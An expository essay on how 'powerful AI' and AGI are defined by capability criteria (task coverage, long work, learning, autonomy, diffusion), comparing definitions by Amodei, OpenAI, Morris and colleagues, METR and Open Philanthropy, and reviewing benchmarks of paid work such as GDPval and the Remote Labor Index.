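# Defining powerful AI by what it can do: task coverage, long work, learning, autonomy and broad diffusion

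## What is "powerful AI", and why define it by what it can do?

"Powerful AI" means artificial intelligence that could do most of the intellectual work people now do, largely on its own and at least as well as human experts. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term to the older "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. Forecasters, companies and governments need to be able to tell when powerful AI has arrived. Most of their tests are capability criteria, which are conditions on what a system can do rather than on how it works inside or how its use affects society.

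The choice of test matters because people can reach opposite conclusions about the same system. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

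Researchers who do have a definition disagree just as much. George Musser interviewed several for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came years ago with the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text), because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks today's systems still fall short, since a truly intelligent one would not need to read the entire internet. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, uses Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but does only what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. They disagree almost entirely about what AGI requires rather than about Astra. Agüera y Arcas cares about generality, Bach about efficient learning and Goertzel about originality,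 so an engineer could answer every factual question about the model without changing any of their minds.

### Process, capability and effect

*Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review, covers 101 definitions for 69 terms. For deciding whether such AI has arrived, the main difference between the definitions is what an observer would have to examine: the system's inner process, its capabilities or its effect on society.

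The philosopher John Searle's "strong AI" is a process definition because it requires that a suitably programmed computer really have a mind and understand things. The term AGI was also partly a process definition at first. Mark Gubrud, writing about military technology in 1997, required systems to rival the human brain "in complexity and speed" and to be usable wherever industry or the military would otherwise need human intelligence. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) argues for dropping the process requirement. Scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine, and current language models perform well without learning the way people do, so likeness to a brain does not seem necessary.

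Capability tests go back at least to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. Morris and colleagues note that, in practice, the game often shows how easy people are to fool. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing it with an "employment test", quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the share of those jobs they can do acceptably measures progress. This improved on Turing's test by assessing paid work, which is closer to what most people want to know about, and by replacing a yes-or-no verdict with a fraction that can rise over time. OpenAI's 2018 Charter similarly defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", though each part of that wording needs interpretation.

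The best-known effect definition is "transformative AI". Holden Karnofsky set it out in 2016 in Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, when the foundation was deciding what kind of AI its grants should address. He defined it as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Other effect definitions quantify the outcome. *AGI*, a short survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, mentions $100 billion in profits and world economic growth of 10%.

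Karnofsky had good reason to look at effects, because AI might change the world through a few abilities while remaining poor at everything else. A system that read the scientific literature, generated hypotheses and designed experiments could speed up technological progress enormously without being able to do most jobs. A large advance in surveillance might matter as much. Any definition that requires breadth will miss such cases, which is an unresolved weakness of capability definitions based on "most tasks".

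A definition based on AI's effects can be applied only after those effects have happened, and even then people must agree on their size. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered Open Philanthropy's definition misunderstood it. By 2019 consultants were discussing how AI was beginning to transform business, and others compared its future impact to that of electricity. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that the changes then under way fell far short of an industrial revolution. It also points out that whether AI surveillance permanently strengthens authoritarian governments depends more on politics than on technology. A definition based on effects therefore measures politics as well as AI, and a government cannot rely on it for warning before the transition.

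Karnofsky evidently saw the problem, because he added a more detailed definition that AI can meet in any of three ways. The first is to be able to do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. The second is to drive the transition itself, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons. The third is to be able to perform, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs in the world in 2016, or for over half of total wages. This last condition, the jobs test, depends only on what AI can do, although the concept it helps define is about AI's effects. Karnofsky expected AI that met the detailed definition to cause a historic transition too, while acknowledging that neither definition strictly implies the other.

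Capability criteria carry the opposite risk, that what a regulator can measure drifts away from what matters. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* calls this "governance misspecification" and gives an example from US export controls in the 1990s. Officials defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed processing speed, had to revise the threshold six times within a decade, and still found the rules less and less effective. A test of what AI can do is a better, though still imperfect, proxy for its importance than the speed of a chip.

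### Could do it, or does do it?

Capability criteria concern whether AI could do a task, not whether anyone uses it for that task. Morris and colleagues make this distinction one of their six principles for defining AGI. They would count a system that could replace workers even if no employer had replaced any, because law, ethics and public opinion can all hold back a system that is technically ready. They criticize the OpenAI Charter's definition because "economically valuable" may suggest that somebody must deploy the system and collect the value.

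Economic forecasts show why AI's capability and its adoption need separate measurements. Anthropic published three scenarios for 2030 in September 2026. In the middle one, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), AI can do half of all knowledge work, mostly autonomously, but people do not yet use it for all of that half. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes the most extreme scenario as probably requiring both AI that improves itself and quick adoption. Anton Korinek, an economist at the company, told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two would show how fast capabilities grow, how fast the technology spreads and how large the productivity gains are. A capability criterion directly addresses only the first of these.

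In practice, it is hard to completely separate what AI can do from whether firms use it. Often a firm can only find out whether AI can do a job by trying it, so adoption is some of the best evidence that it can. Low adoption is much weaker evidence that it can't, because it could mean either that the AI fails or that firms haven't tried it yet.

### Amodei's definition

Amodei gave his definition in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024 about how AI could improve the world. He disliked "AGI" as an imprecise term with too much science fiction and hype attached, and wanted a clear threshold from which to count the following five to ten years. He had in mind a model, or several interacting models, with six properties:

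- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
- It has every interface available to a person working remotely: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access. It can order materials, direct experiments or give instructions to people, and does all this more skilfully than the most capable humans in the world.
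- It can take on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and complete them autonomously, as a smart employee would, asking for clarification where necessary.
- It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computing resources that trained it can run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where the physical world or other software slows it down.
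- The copies can work independently or together, perhaps with some groups fine-tuned (given extra training) for particular tasks.

Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The properties vary widely in difficulty. He noted that the AI of 2024 already worked at about the speed he specified, reading a page in a couple of seconds and writing one in perhaps twenty. Superhuman skill at everything a remote worker can do is far harder to achieve. Taken literally, it includes sales calls and staff management as well as mathematics. The number of copies depends on computing capacity as much as on intelligence, so a company with a brilliant model and few chips would not have powerful AI in this sense.

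Amodei repeated the definition almost word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), this time to mark the level of AI that he thinks endangers civilisation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he still placed powerful AI in the future. He wrote that AI has so far improved predictably as developers add computing power, and that powerful AI is likely to follow if this continues for a year or two.

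The six properties leave out three things that other people ask of advanced AI. One is continual learning, which means getting lastingly better at a job by doing it. Amodei counts learning as part of intelligence, and a footnote on how AI learns from the world mentions both ordinary training and temporary learning from material the model is given. But a system could meet the definition even if a copy that finished a week's work started the next week knowing no more than before.

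The definition also doesn't require self-improvement. In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI would probably lead to self-improvement, but with a smaller effect than readers might imagine because other bottlenecks would come to dominate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September 2026, he reported that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. By his account, self-improvement now seems to be starting before powerful AI exists.

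Finally, the definition covers a supply of labour, in the form of millions of copies, but does not require anyone outside the datacenter to benefit. Amodei discusses how the benefits might spread separately. He guesses, for instance, that perhaps half of AI-driven health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI.

### How the definitions compare

The table compares Amodei's definition with five others. The entry for Morris and colleagues is "Competent AGI", the level they think best matches most earlier ideas of AGI. METR's definition is AI that "automates" the great bulk of non-physical work to an expert standard, including complicated projects that last months.

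| Definition | Nearly all economic tasks | Long pieces of work | Lasting learning on the job | Work without supervision | Improving AI itself | Broad use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Most intellectual fields and all remote work | Up to weeks | No | Yes, with questions when needed | No, but expected | No |
| OpenAI Charter | Most economically valuable work | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, "highly autonomous" | No | Unclear |
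| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | Most non-physical tasks | Not stated | Must learn new skills; keeping them not stated | On a separate scale | No | No, explicitly |
| METR | Vast majority of non-physical work | Months | Not stated | Implied | No | Unclear: "automates" could mean "can" or "does" |
| Open Philanthropy, historic transition | No | No | No | No | No | In practice, yes |
| Open Philanthropy, jobs test | Most jobs, or over half of wages | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, "unaided" | No | No |

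None of the six definitions includes every criterion. The full list combines criteria that different authors set for different purposes, so a system could meet several of the definitions without meeting every criterion on the list.

Two definitions may share a criterion but set very different thresholds for it. To operationalise a criterion, or turn it into a test that different people could apply with the same result, someone has to specify at least five more things.

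The most obvious choice is which tasks to count. Karnofsky's jobs test uses the tasks of 2016, so the list doesn't change as machines take over old work and people invent new work. Whether the test measures jobs or wages also matters. Well-paid work makes up a larger share of wages than of jobs, so AI could meet a wage threshold while still being unable to do most of the world's full-time jobs.

Definitions also differ in which humans they compare AI with. Morris and colleagues use only adults who have the skill in question, so a test of English writing leaves out people who cannot write English. Competent AGI has to match the median of that group on most tasks and Expert AGI the top tenth, whereas Amodei's standard is the best in the world. Forecasts of when AI will match a median accountant and when it will match the best one alive could differ by years.

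Definitions of powerful AI usually don't state the required success rate. Neither Amodei nor the OpenAI Charter gives a figure, though an AI that finishes a week-long project half the time is much less useful than one that nearly always does. Morris and colleagues reject the claim that the language models of 2023 were already AGI partly because a model that can attempt almost anything but is not reliably correct has breadth without performance.

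Most definitions also leave out cost; Karnofsky's jobs test is the exception. Amodei himself notes that AI could be better than people at everything but still too expensive for some tasks, which people would then keep doing.

Finally, the help a system gets from people or the software around it can be enough to decide the result. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can explore unfamiliar environments and work out their goals without instructions. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

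## What does it mean for AI to cover nearly all economic tasks?

Most definitions of powerful AI include a claim about task coverage, meaning the share of a stated set of economic tasks that AI can do to a stated standard of quality and cost. Checking a claim that AI can do "most economically valuable work" requires a list of the tasks people do for pay and a rule for adding them up.

### Breaking jobs into tasks

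Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, because machines often take over only part of a job. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh take this approach and order the economy's tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by how much computation a machine needs for each one. As technology improves, automation extends to more complex tasks. In one version of the model, it never covers every task, so some tasks, and therefore some jobs, always remain for people. AI in that economy could never meet a definition that requires it to do every task, though it could meet one that requires nearly all. Korinek and Suh add that the remaining tasks might also be ones that society chooses not to automate.

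Researchers often take their list of tasks from O*NET, a database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. The August 2026 release contains 18,838 tasks across more than 900 occupations, about 20 each. Human factors engineers, for instance, fit equipment and workplaces to the people who use them. Their tasks include interviewing users, writing reports and inspecting work sites for physical hazards. A language model can do only some of this work, such as writing reports, because it can't walk around a site.

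Anyone who uses the list has to decide which tasks count. According to the notes on its *Task Statements* file, a task is "core" to an occupation if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance rating is at least 3.0. The rest are "supplemental", and leaving them out could raise or lower AI's score. The *Task Ratings* file covers importance, relevance and frequency, but not how many hours a task takes or how much of a worker's pay it accounts for. Researchers who want to weight tasks by hours or pay have to estimate those figures or find them elsewhere.

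Michael Handel's evaluation of the database, _The O*NET content model_, praises its scope and large samples of workers but finds significant gaps, duplication and vague wording. Overlap between tasks matters a lot for measuring coverage. Each task belongs to exactly one occupation, so report writing appears under many jobs, and an AI that writes good reports gets credit for each one. The database also groups similar tasks into 2,087 "detailed work activities", and counting these instead would give that AI much less credit for the same skill.

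There are at least four ways to turn a list of tasks into a percentage: count the tasks, weight them by hours, weight them by wages, or count only the jobs that AI can do completely. Published estimates use different methods. *AI Will Reshape More Jobs Than It Replaces*, from the consultancy BCG, weights each task by its share of the time spent in a role. Centre for Future Generations' *AI labour shocks* quotes one projection that automation could take over up to 30% of US work hours by 2030, and another estimate that 32% of working Europeans risk being replaced by AI. These figures are similar but don't support each other, because the first is a share of hours and the second is a share of workers.

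A single study can produce very different numbers. Indeed Hiring Lab's *AI at Work Report 2025* (2025) estimates that generative AI could "highly" transform 26% of the jobs posted on the site over a year, and that 46% of the skills in a typical US posting are due for "hybrid transformation", in which AI does much of the routine work and people oversee it. Neither number is the share of work that AI can do alone, though a headline could easily present either that way.

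### Ten jobs and a hundred tasks

Suppose an economy has ten jobs, each consisting of ten tasks that take the same time and earn the same pay, and AI can do 90 of the 100 tasks. Coverage is then 90% whether measured by tasks, hours or wages. Coverage measured by whole jobs depends on how the other ten tasks are distributed. It is 0% if each job has one of them and 90% if they are all in the same job.

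When tasks differ in length or pay, the share of tasks AI covers can also differ from the share of hours or wages it covers. If AI can do nine of the ten tasks in every job, but the tenth takes half the working week, it covers 90% of tasks but only 50% of hours. If AI can do every task in nine out of ten jobs and none in the tenth, and the tenth pays as much as the other nine combined, it covers 90% of jobs but only 50% of wages.

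Whole jobs are even harder to cover if each occupation has 20 tasks instead of ten. If AI could do 95% of tasks and the gaps fell at random, it could do every task in only about 36% of occupations (0.95 to the power of 20). To cover 90% of occupations, it would need to do about 99.5% of tasks. Real gaps probably cluster, for example in jobs with a lot of physical work, so AI would cover more whole occupations than this calculation implies. Even so, AI that can do 95% of tasks could fully cover far fewer than 95% of occupations.

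Workers could also lose their jobs even if AI covers no whole job. In the version of the example with one gap per job, the ten leftover tasks add up to one full-time job, so an employer could give them all to one person and do without the other nine. Whether this works depends on how easily the leftover tasks can be separated from the rest. An engineer inspecting a site may need to remember what users said in their interviews, and someone brought in only for the inspection might miss a hazard the users had complained about.

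The same problem can make task counts overstate what AI can do. A list of tasks leaves out much of the work of connecting them, such as noticing that the interviews have changed what to look for in the inspection. AI that can do all 20 tasks separately might still fail at the job. Whole-job tests are stricter partly because they include this connecting work.

### What the main definitions require

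In OpenAI's Charter, "most" economically valuable work presumably means more than half, but the Charter doesn't specify whether to measure work by wages, hours or something else. A system without a body could reach half of all wages more easily than half of all hours, since desk work tends to pay better than manual work. The Charter also has no cost condition, so AI that did accounting better than any human accountant but cost ten times as much would count. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) rates definitions of AGI on five criteria, including how testable they are and how clearly they specify the human comparison, and gives the Charter "partial" on all five.

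Small changes in wording can shift the threshold without comment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes its definition as similar to the Charter's. But it requires work "at or above human level", so a system that only equals people would pass, whereas the Charter requires it to outperform them.

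Expert surveys have used the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for two different standards. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey used it for machines able to work in most professions no worse than a typical person does. The more recent surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues require unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine as good as a typical worker in 60% of professions would meet the older standard but fall far short of the newer one. Sarma and colleagues quote the older wording when they report a result from one of the newer surveys.

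Grace and colleagues also asked about "full automation of labour", which applies the same standard to every occupation instead of every task. The two milestones should arrive at about the same time, because machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, but researchers' median dates were 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation requires deployment as well as capability, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. More likely, people judge the same prospect differently when they picture jobs rather than tasks, perhaps because a job brings to mind the work of connecting tasks, which a task list leaves out.

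In a 2025 interview with Lenny's Newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann discussed his "economic Turing test", which doesn't use a task list. As Fletcher and Khan (2026) describe it in *Pathways to AGI*, an AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer decides to hire it. Mann would say transformative AI has arrived once AI can pass for 50% of "money-weighted" jobs. *Economic Turing Test*, a summary of the idea, suggests testing a representative basket of jobs, much as statisticians use a basket of goods to compare prices between countries.

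One advantage of this test is that an employer deciding whether to keep a worker cares about the whole job, including the parts nobody wrote down. Another is that concealing the AI's identity removes any prejudice against hiring a machine, so the test measures capability more closely than real hiring would. But employers often make bad hires, and the concealment is hard to maintain in any job where colleagues expect to meet the new recruit. If physical jobs such as plumbing stay in the basket, AI without a robot body will fail nearly all of them, and to reach 50% it would have to pass in jobs that account for most of the pay in the remainder.

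Another threshold, which Aguilera Briones describes as common in forecasting and risk work, is AI that could feasibly automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025. This is much more demanding than Mann's 50%, and it specifies which year's roles to count. But "roles" could mean kinds of job or individual positions. If it means kinds of job, an occupation with a few thousand workers counts as much as one with millions.

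*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives what may be the most demanding of these definitions. Its "Replacement AI" performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people, making human labour economically obsolete. The paper defines AGI separately, as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. That adult may know nothing about tax law or welding, so a system could be AGI in this sense and still be unable to do many jobs.

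| Definition | What it counts | Share | Quality | Cost | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter | Economically valuable work | "Most", unit not stated | Better than humans | Not stated | Not excluded |
| HLMI, older survey | Professions | Most | At least equal to a typical human | Not stated | Not excluded |
| HLMI, newer surveys | Tasks | All | Better than human workers | Cheaper | Included |
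| Full automation of labour | Occupations | All | Better than human workers | Cheaper | Included |
| Economic Turing test | Jobs, weighted by money | 50% | Good enough to be hired | Not stated | Not stated |
| 90% threshold | Roles of 2025 | Over 90% | Not stated | Not stated | Not excluded |
| Replacement AI | Tasks | "Almost all" | More effective than people | More affordable | Included |

*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) points out that AI may be technically able to do a task before using it makes economic sense. AI could therefore meet a definition that has no cost condition years before anyone had a financial reason to use it.

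The cost of using an AI also includes any time people spend checking its work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the range of work AI agents can do cheaply is growing faster than people's capacity to oversee it. If a lawyer has to reread every contract an AI drafts, the cost of each contract includes the lawyer's time. Two people could therefore agree about what an AI can do and what its computing costs, but disagree about whether it is cheaper than a person because one of them trusts it more and would check it less.

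A definition can also set requirements for speed, scale and cost. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses "transformative AGI" because plain "AGI" could describe systems that work slowly, at small scale or at great expense. Self-driving vehicles that automated every driving job would not be enough to meet its standard.

### The moving baseline

The tasks in the economy change over time, partly because of automation. According to the Carnegie Endowment, 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. A machine that could do every job of 1940 would still have left most workers in 2018 with work to do. On a much smaller scale, the current US database includes 338 new or revised task statements that its compilers have proposed for future data collection.

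Automation also changes what tasks are worth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that wages for complex but easily measured work will fall towards the cost of the computing power needed to do it, however prestigious the work used to be. This creates a problem for any definition based on economic value, because AI can shrink its own measured share of the economy by making tasks cheaper. Suppose that one group of tasks is worth $60 billion a year and all other work is worth $40 billion. AI learns to do the first group at a tenth of the price, and people buy the same amount as before. AI can then do 60% of the economy's work measured at the old prices, but only 13% ($6 billion out of $46 billion) at the new ones, even though it is no less capable.

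If people buy more of the cheap work, the fall in its total value will be smaller. But AI could take over one valuable field after another without ever accounting for "most economically valuable work" at current prices, because value would keep moving to the work that only people could do.

A definition therefore has to fix a year or accept a shifting target. The 90% threshold uses 2025, and Holden Karnofsky's jobs test, described earlier, uses 2016. A fixed list of jobs makes it clear in ten years what a forecast made today referred to, but the list gradually becomes outdated. AI might cover 90% of the roles of 2025 when half of all workers have jobs that didn't exist in 2025, some of them created by AI.

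A task list that changes with the economy is the right standard for judging whether there will be paid work left for people. Replacement AI makes human labour obsolete, so it has to keep up with new tasks as people invent them. But a changing list is a poor standard for tracking progress, since coverage could fall from one year to the next while AI was improving. It is probably sensible to publish two coverage figures, one for a fixed list and one for the current economy.

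Cost thresholds can drift in the same way. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* uses a benchmark of $25 an hour in 2023 dollars, and notes that such pay could become much more common after twenty years of economic growth. If wages rise well above that level, AI that costs $40 an hour could be cheaper than most workers and still fail the test.

### Is economic value the right thing to measure?

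Hendrycks and colleagues object to the $100 billion profit threshold that Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly adopted, arguing that economic value has little to do with intelligence. They give the example of the iPhone, which can generate billions of dollars although nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. I think this objection is decisive against profit thresholds. Fletcher and Khan add that it is unclear what it would mean for AGI to "generate" the profit. If income from a company's AI products counts, the company could reach the threshold by selling a mediocre product for long enough.

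The iPhone is a much weaker objection to definitions based on task coverage. It earns a lot of money but can't do most people's jobs, so it would fail every test in the table. Aguilera Briones makes a better argument against coverage. A machine can displace a worker because it is cheap and works at scale, without matching the worker's mind at all. It can also match human thinking where there is no labour market. Caring for a relative or bringing up a child takes considerable intelligence, but a definition based on paid work leaves out AI's ability to help with either.

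The usual reply, which Aguilera Briones also sets out, is that people care about AGI largely because of its effect on work, so a definition should measure that effect directly. This seems right for a finance ministry planning its tax revenue, which needs to know whether machines can do the work at an acceptable price, regardless of whether they think as people do. But a high coverage figure should not be taken as a measure of how intelligent a system is.

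The difference between specialised and general AI matters even to the finance ministry when people invent new kinds of work. Thousands of specialised programs and robots, each limited to its own tasks, could together cover 90% of the tasks of 2025. A single general system could cover the same share, with the same effect on existing jobs. But if the systems were specialised, engineers would have to build another one for each new kind of work, and workers would have the job to themselves in the meantime. A general system might be able to do the new work from the first day.

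## How much paid work can AI systems do today?

No test covers every task in the economy, so researchers collect samples of paid work, give them to AI systems and judge the results. The two best-known samples, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, both came out in autumn 2025 and produced very different results. On GDPval, the best AI did at least as well as a human expert almost half the time. On the Remote Labor Index, the best AI finished one project in forty to a professional standard. AI has improved a lot on both since then, but the results still differ.

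### GDPval

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to sample office work from across the US economy. It covers 44 mainly digital occupations, the ones with the highest total wages in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Together these occupations earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and an expert needs about seven hours for the average task. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a client, using a price spreadsheet and international health standards available online.

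Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's, without labels, and judge which is better. In the first round, on a public subset of 220 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. According to Brand and Burnham, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties).

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval on the public tasks, using an AI judge to compare the work of different models. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with a rating of 1866 on Elo, the rating system used in chess. The comparison includes no human work, so this rating can't be converted into a share of tasks on which AI matches a professional. Artificial Analysis (2026) reset the scale in September, so older ratings aren't comparable with current ones.

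### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses a sample of 240 freelance projects. Most are copies of past work bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each project includes a brief, the input files and the product the freelancer delivered. One project was to make interior design renderings of an apartment, and another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a specific list of instruments. Projects took freelancers 29 hours and cost $633 on average, but the medians were only 11.5 hours and $200.

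Three evaluators compare the AI's product with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as the commissioned work. The share of projects that pass is the "automation rate". An agent called Manus had the best rate in the first round, 2.5%. In October 2026, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.92%. These rates correspond to 51, 50 and 43 projects out of 240, so Opus leads Astra by one project. A different random selection of 240 projects could easily have moved any of these scores by five percentage points.

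Some of the improvement comes from better testing conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by summer 2026 agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI to criticise their drafts. But better conditions can't explain all of the improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the first upgrades to the time limit and software. Under the summer conditions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, although Fable 5 also had a budget three times as large.

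### Why the two tests disagreed

In 2025, GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, so the difference between the two tests' results does not come from testing different models.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* suggests that AI systems do better on GDPval than on freelance work because GDPval's instructions are detailed and freelance instructions are often vague. There is some evidence for this, as GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, removing hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem. However, Brand and Burnham find that GDPval and the freelance test both supply all the information a worker needs, so missing information is unlikely to be the main reason. Freelance clients also ask for more. A GDPval task usually requires one document, whereas a freelance project might require a 3D model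 of a pair of earbuds plus five animations of their features, and one missing piece can make the whole project fail. Mazeika and colleagues found that 36% of the AI systems' freelance submissions were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files.

The difference in grading should, if anything, have helped AI on the Remote Labor Index. A usable report loses on GDPval if the human's report is slightly better, but a client might well accept it. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts re-examine a sample of GPT-5's losses. The experts most often rated the work "acceptable but subpar", and rated only about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. If that sample is typical, at most about 18% of all GPT-5's work on GDPval was unusable (29% of the 61% that did not win). GPT-5 would then score 39% by preference and over 80% by usability, which makes its 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects even more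 striking.

Differences in file types and tools probably explain most of the gap. GDPval consists largely of research and writing tasks that produce text or Microsoft Office files. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of design, video, audio and 3D work, because evaluators had to be able to check the results by eye or ear in a web viewer. In 2025, AI systems were much worse at this kind of work and at using the software for it. GPT-5 scored 1.7% when it worked through text commands and 0.8% when it had a screen to click on. Agents were also bad at checking their work, and some delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. The few projects they completed were mostly audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for charts.

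The evidence is mixed on whether task length also explains the difference. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects take people about four times as long on average as GDPval's tasks, and models did worse on longer tasks within GDPval. But the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index, although METR's time horizons, which measure the longest tasks AI can finish, assume one. Current models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a professional, but they can do some coding in minutes that would take a person hours.

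The gap between the best GDPval and freelance scores was 45 percentage points in the first results and had grown to 70 by February 2026, when the scores were 74% and 4%. The freelance score has since risen to 21%, so the gap would still be more than 50 points even if the best GDPval score had stayed at 74%. The ratio between the two scores has fallen from 19 to 1 in the first results to perhaps 4 to 1 now.

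### Newer tests of AI agents

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) introduces a larger test, built with more than 250 industry experts. It has over 1,000 long tasks from 55 fields of non-physical work, with outcomes that graders can verify. According to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, the first leader, GPT-5.5, fully passed 24.0% of the tasks and had a mean score of 42.8%, which includes credit for partly finished work. The average pass rate on the hardest tier was below 1%. In September, OpenAI reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society quotes this figure without specifying whether it is a pass rate or a mean score, so the gain since June could be about 35 points or about 17.

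| Test | Tasks | Source of tasks | Grading | First best result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320, of which 220 public | Professionals in 44 occupations | Experts choose between AI's work and a professional's | 47.6% (2025) | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | Mostly past freelance projects | Would a client accept it, judged against the freelancer's work? | 2.5% (2025) | 21.25% (October 2026) |
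| Agents' Last Exam | Over 1,000 | Industry experts | Verifiable outcomes | 24.0% passed, 42.8% mean score (June 2026) | 59.3%, measure not specified (September 2026) |

AutomationBench tests whether agents can automate workflows. OpenAI reported a score of 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, according to AGI Society. Artificial Analysis has since added a version of the test to its index of AI ability. That version's questions are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers.

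The coding company Cognition uses a standard closer to a client's acceptance. Its FrontierCode 2.0, launched in October 2026, grades AI-written software changes on whether the project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Towards AI's *TAI #209* gives 29.3% for Fable 5 in June, but on the "Diamond" set of an earlier version, so the gap between the two scores does not measure progress.

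Real offices are messier than most of these tests. The company Mercor tries to imitate that mess in its APEX-Agents test by hiding the relevant files among duplicates and unrelated projects. The 480 tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. They take an expert only about two hours, but the best model in February 2026 scored 30%, far below the best score on GDPval, whose tasks take longer. The mess may be one reason, but Mercor also deliberately made the tasks hard for AI.

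Epoch AI, the research organisation where Burnham works, tested six models more directly by trying them on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the organisation's standard for an employee. One employer's experience is limited evidence, but Epoch knows what its own work requires, and these were some of the strongest public models of November 2026. Wiblin (2026) lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

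### From a score to task coverage

Readers can interpret a score as task coverage only if they know exactly what the test measured. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) recommends that every work test specify four things: the activity it represents, the setting, the product the worker has to deliver, and the part of that product that counts towards the score. The last two can easily differ, as when a task requires a full financial model but the grader checks only the final number.

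The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring coverage directly. Opus 5.5 completes 21% of the index's 240 projects to a standard that clients would accept. Partly finished projects don't count, and a $200 logo counts as much as a $10,000 animation. In the first round, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, so its coverage by value was 1.2%, about half as high.

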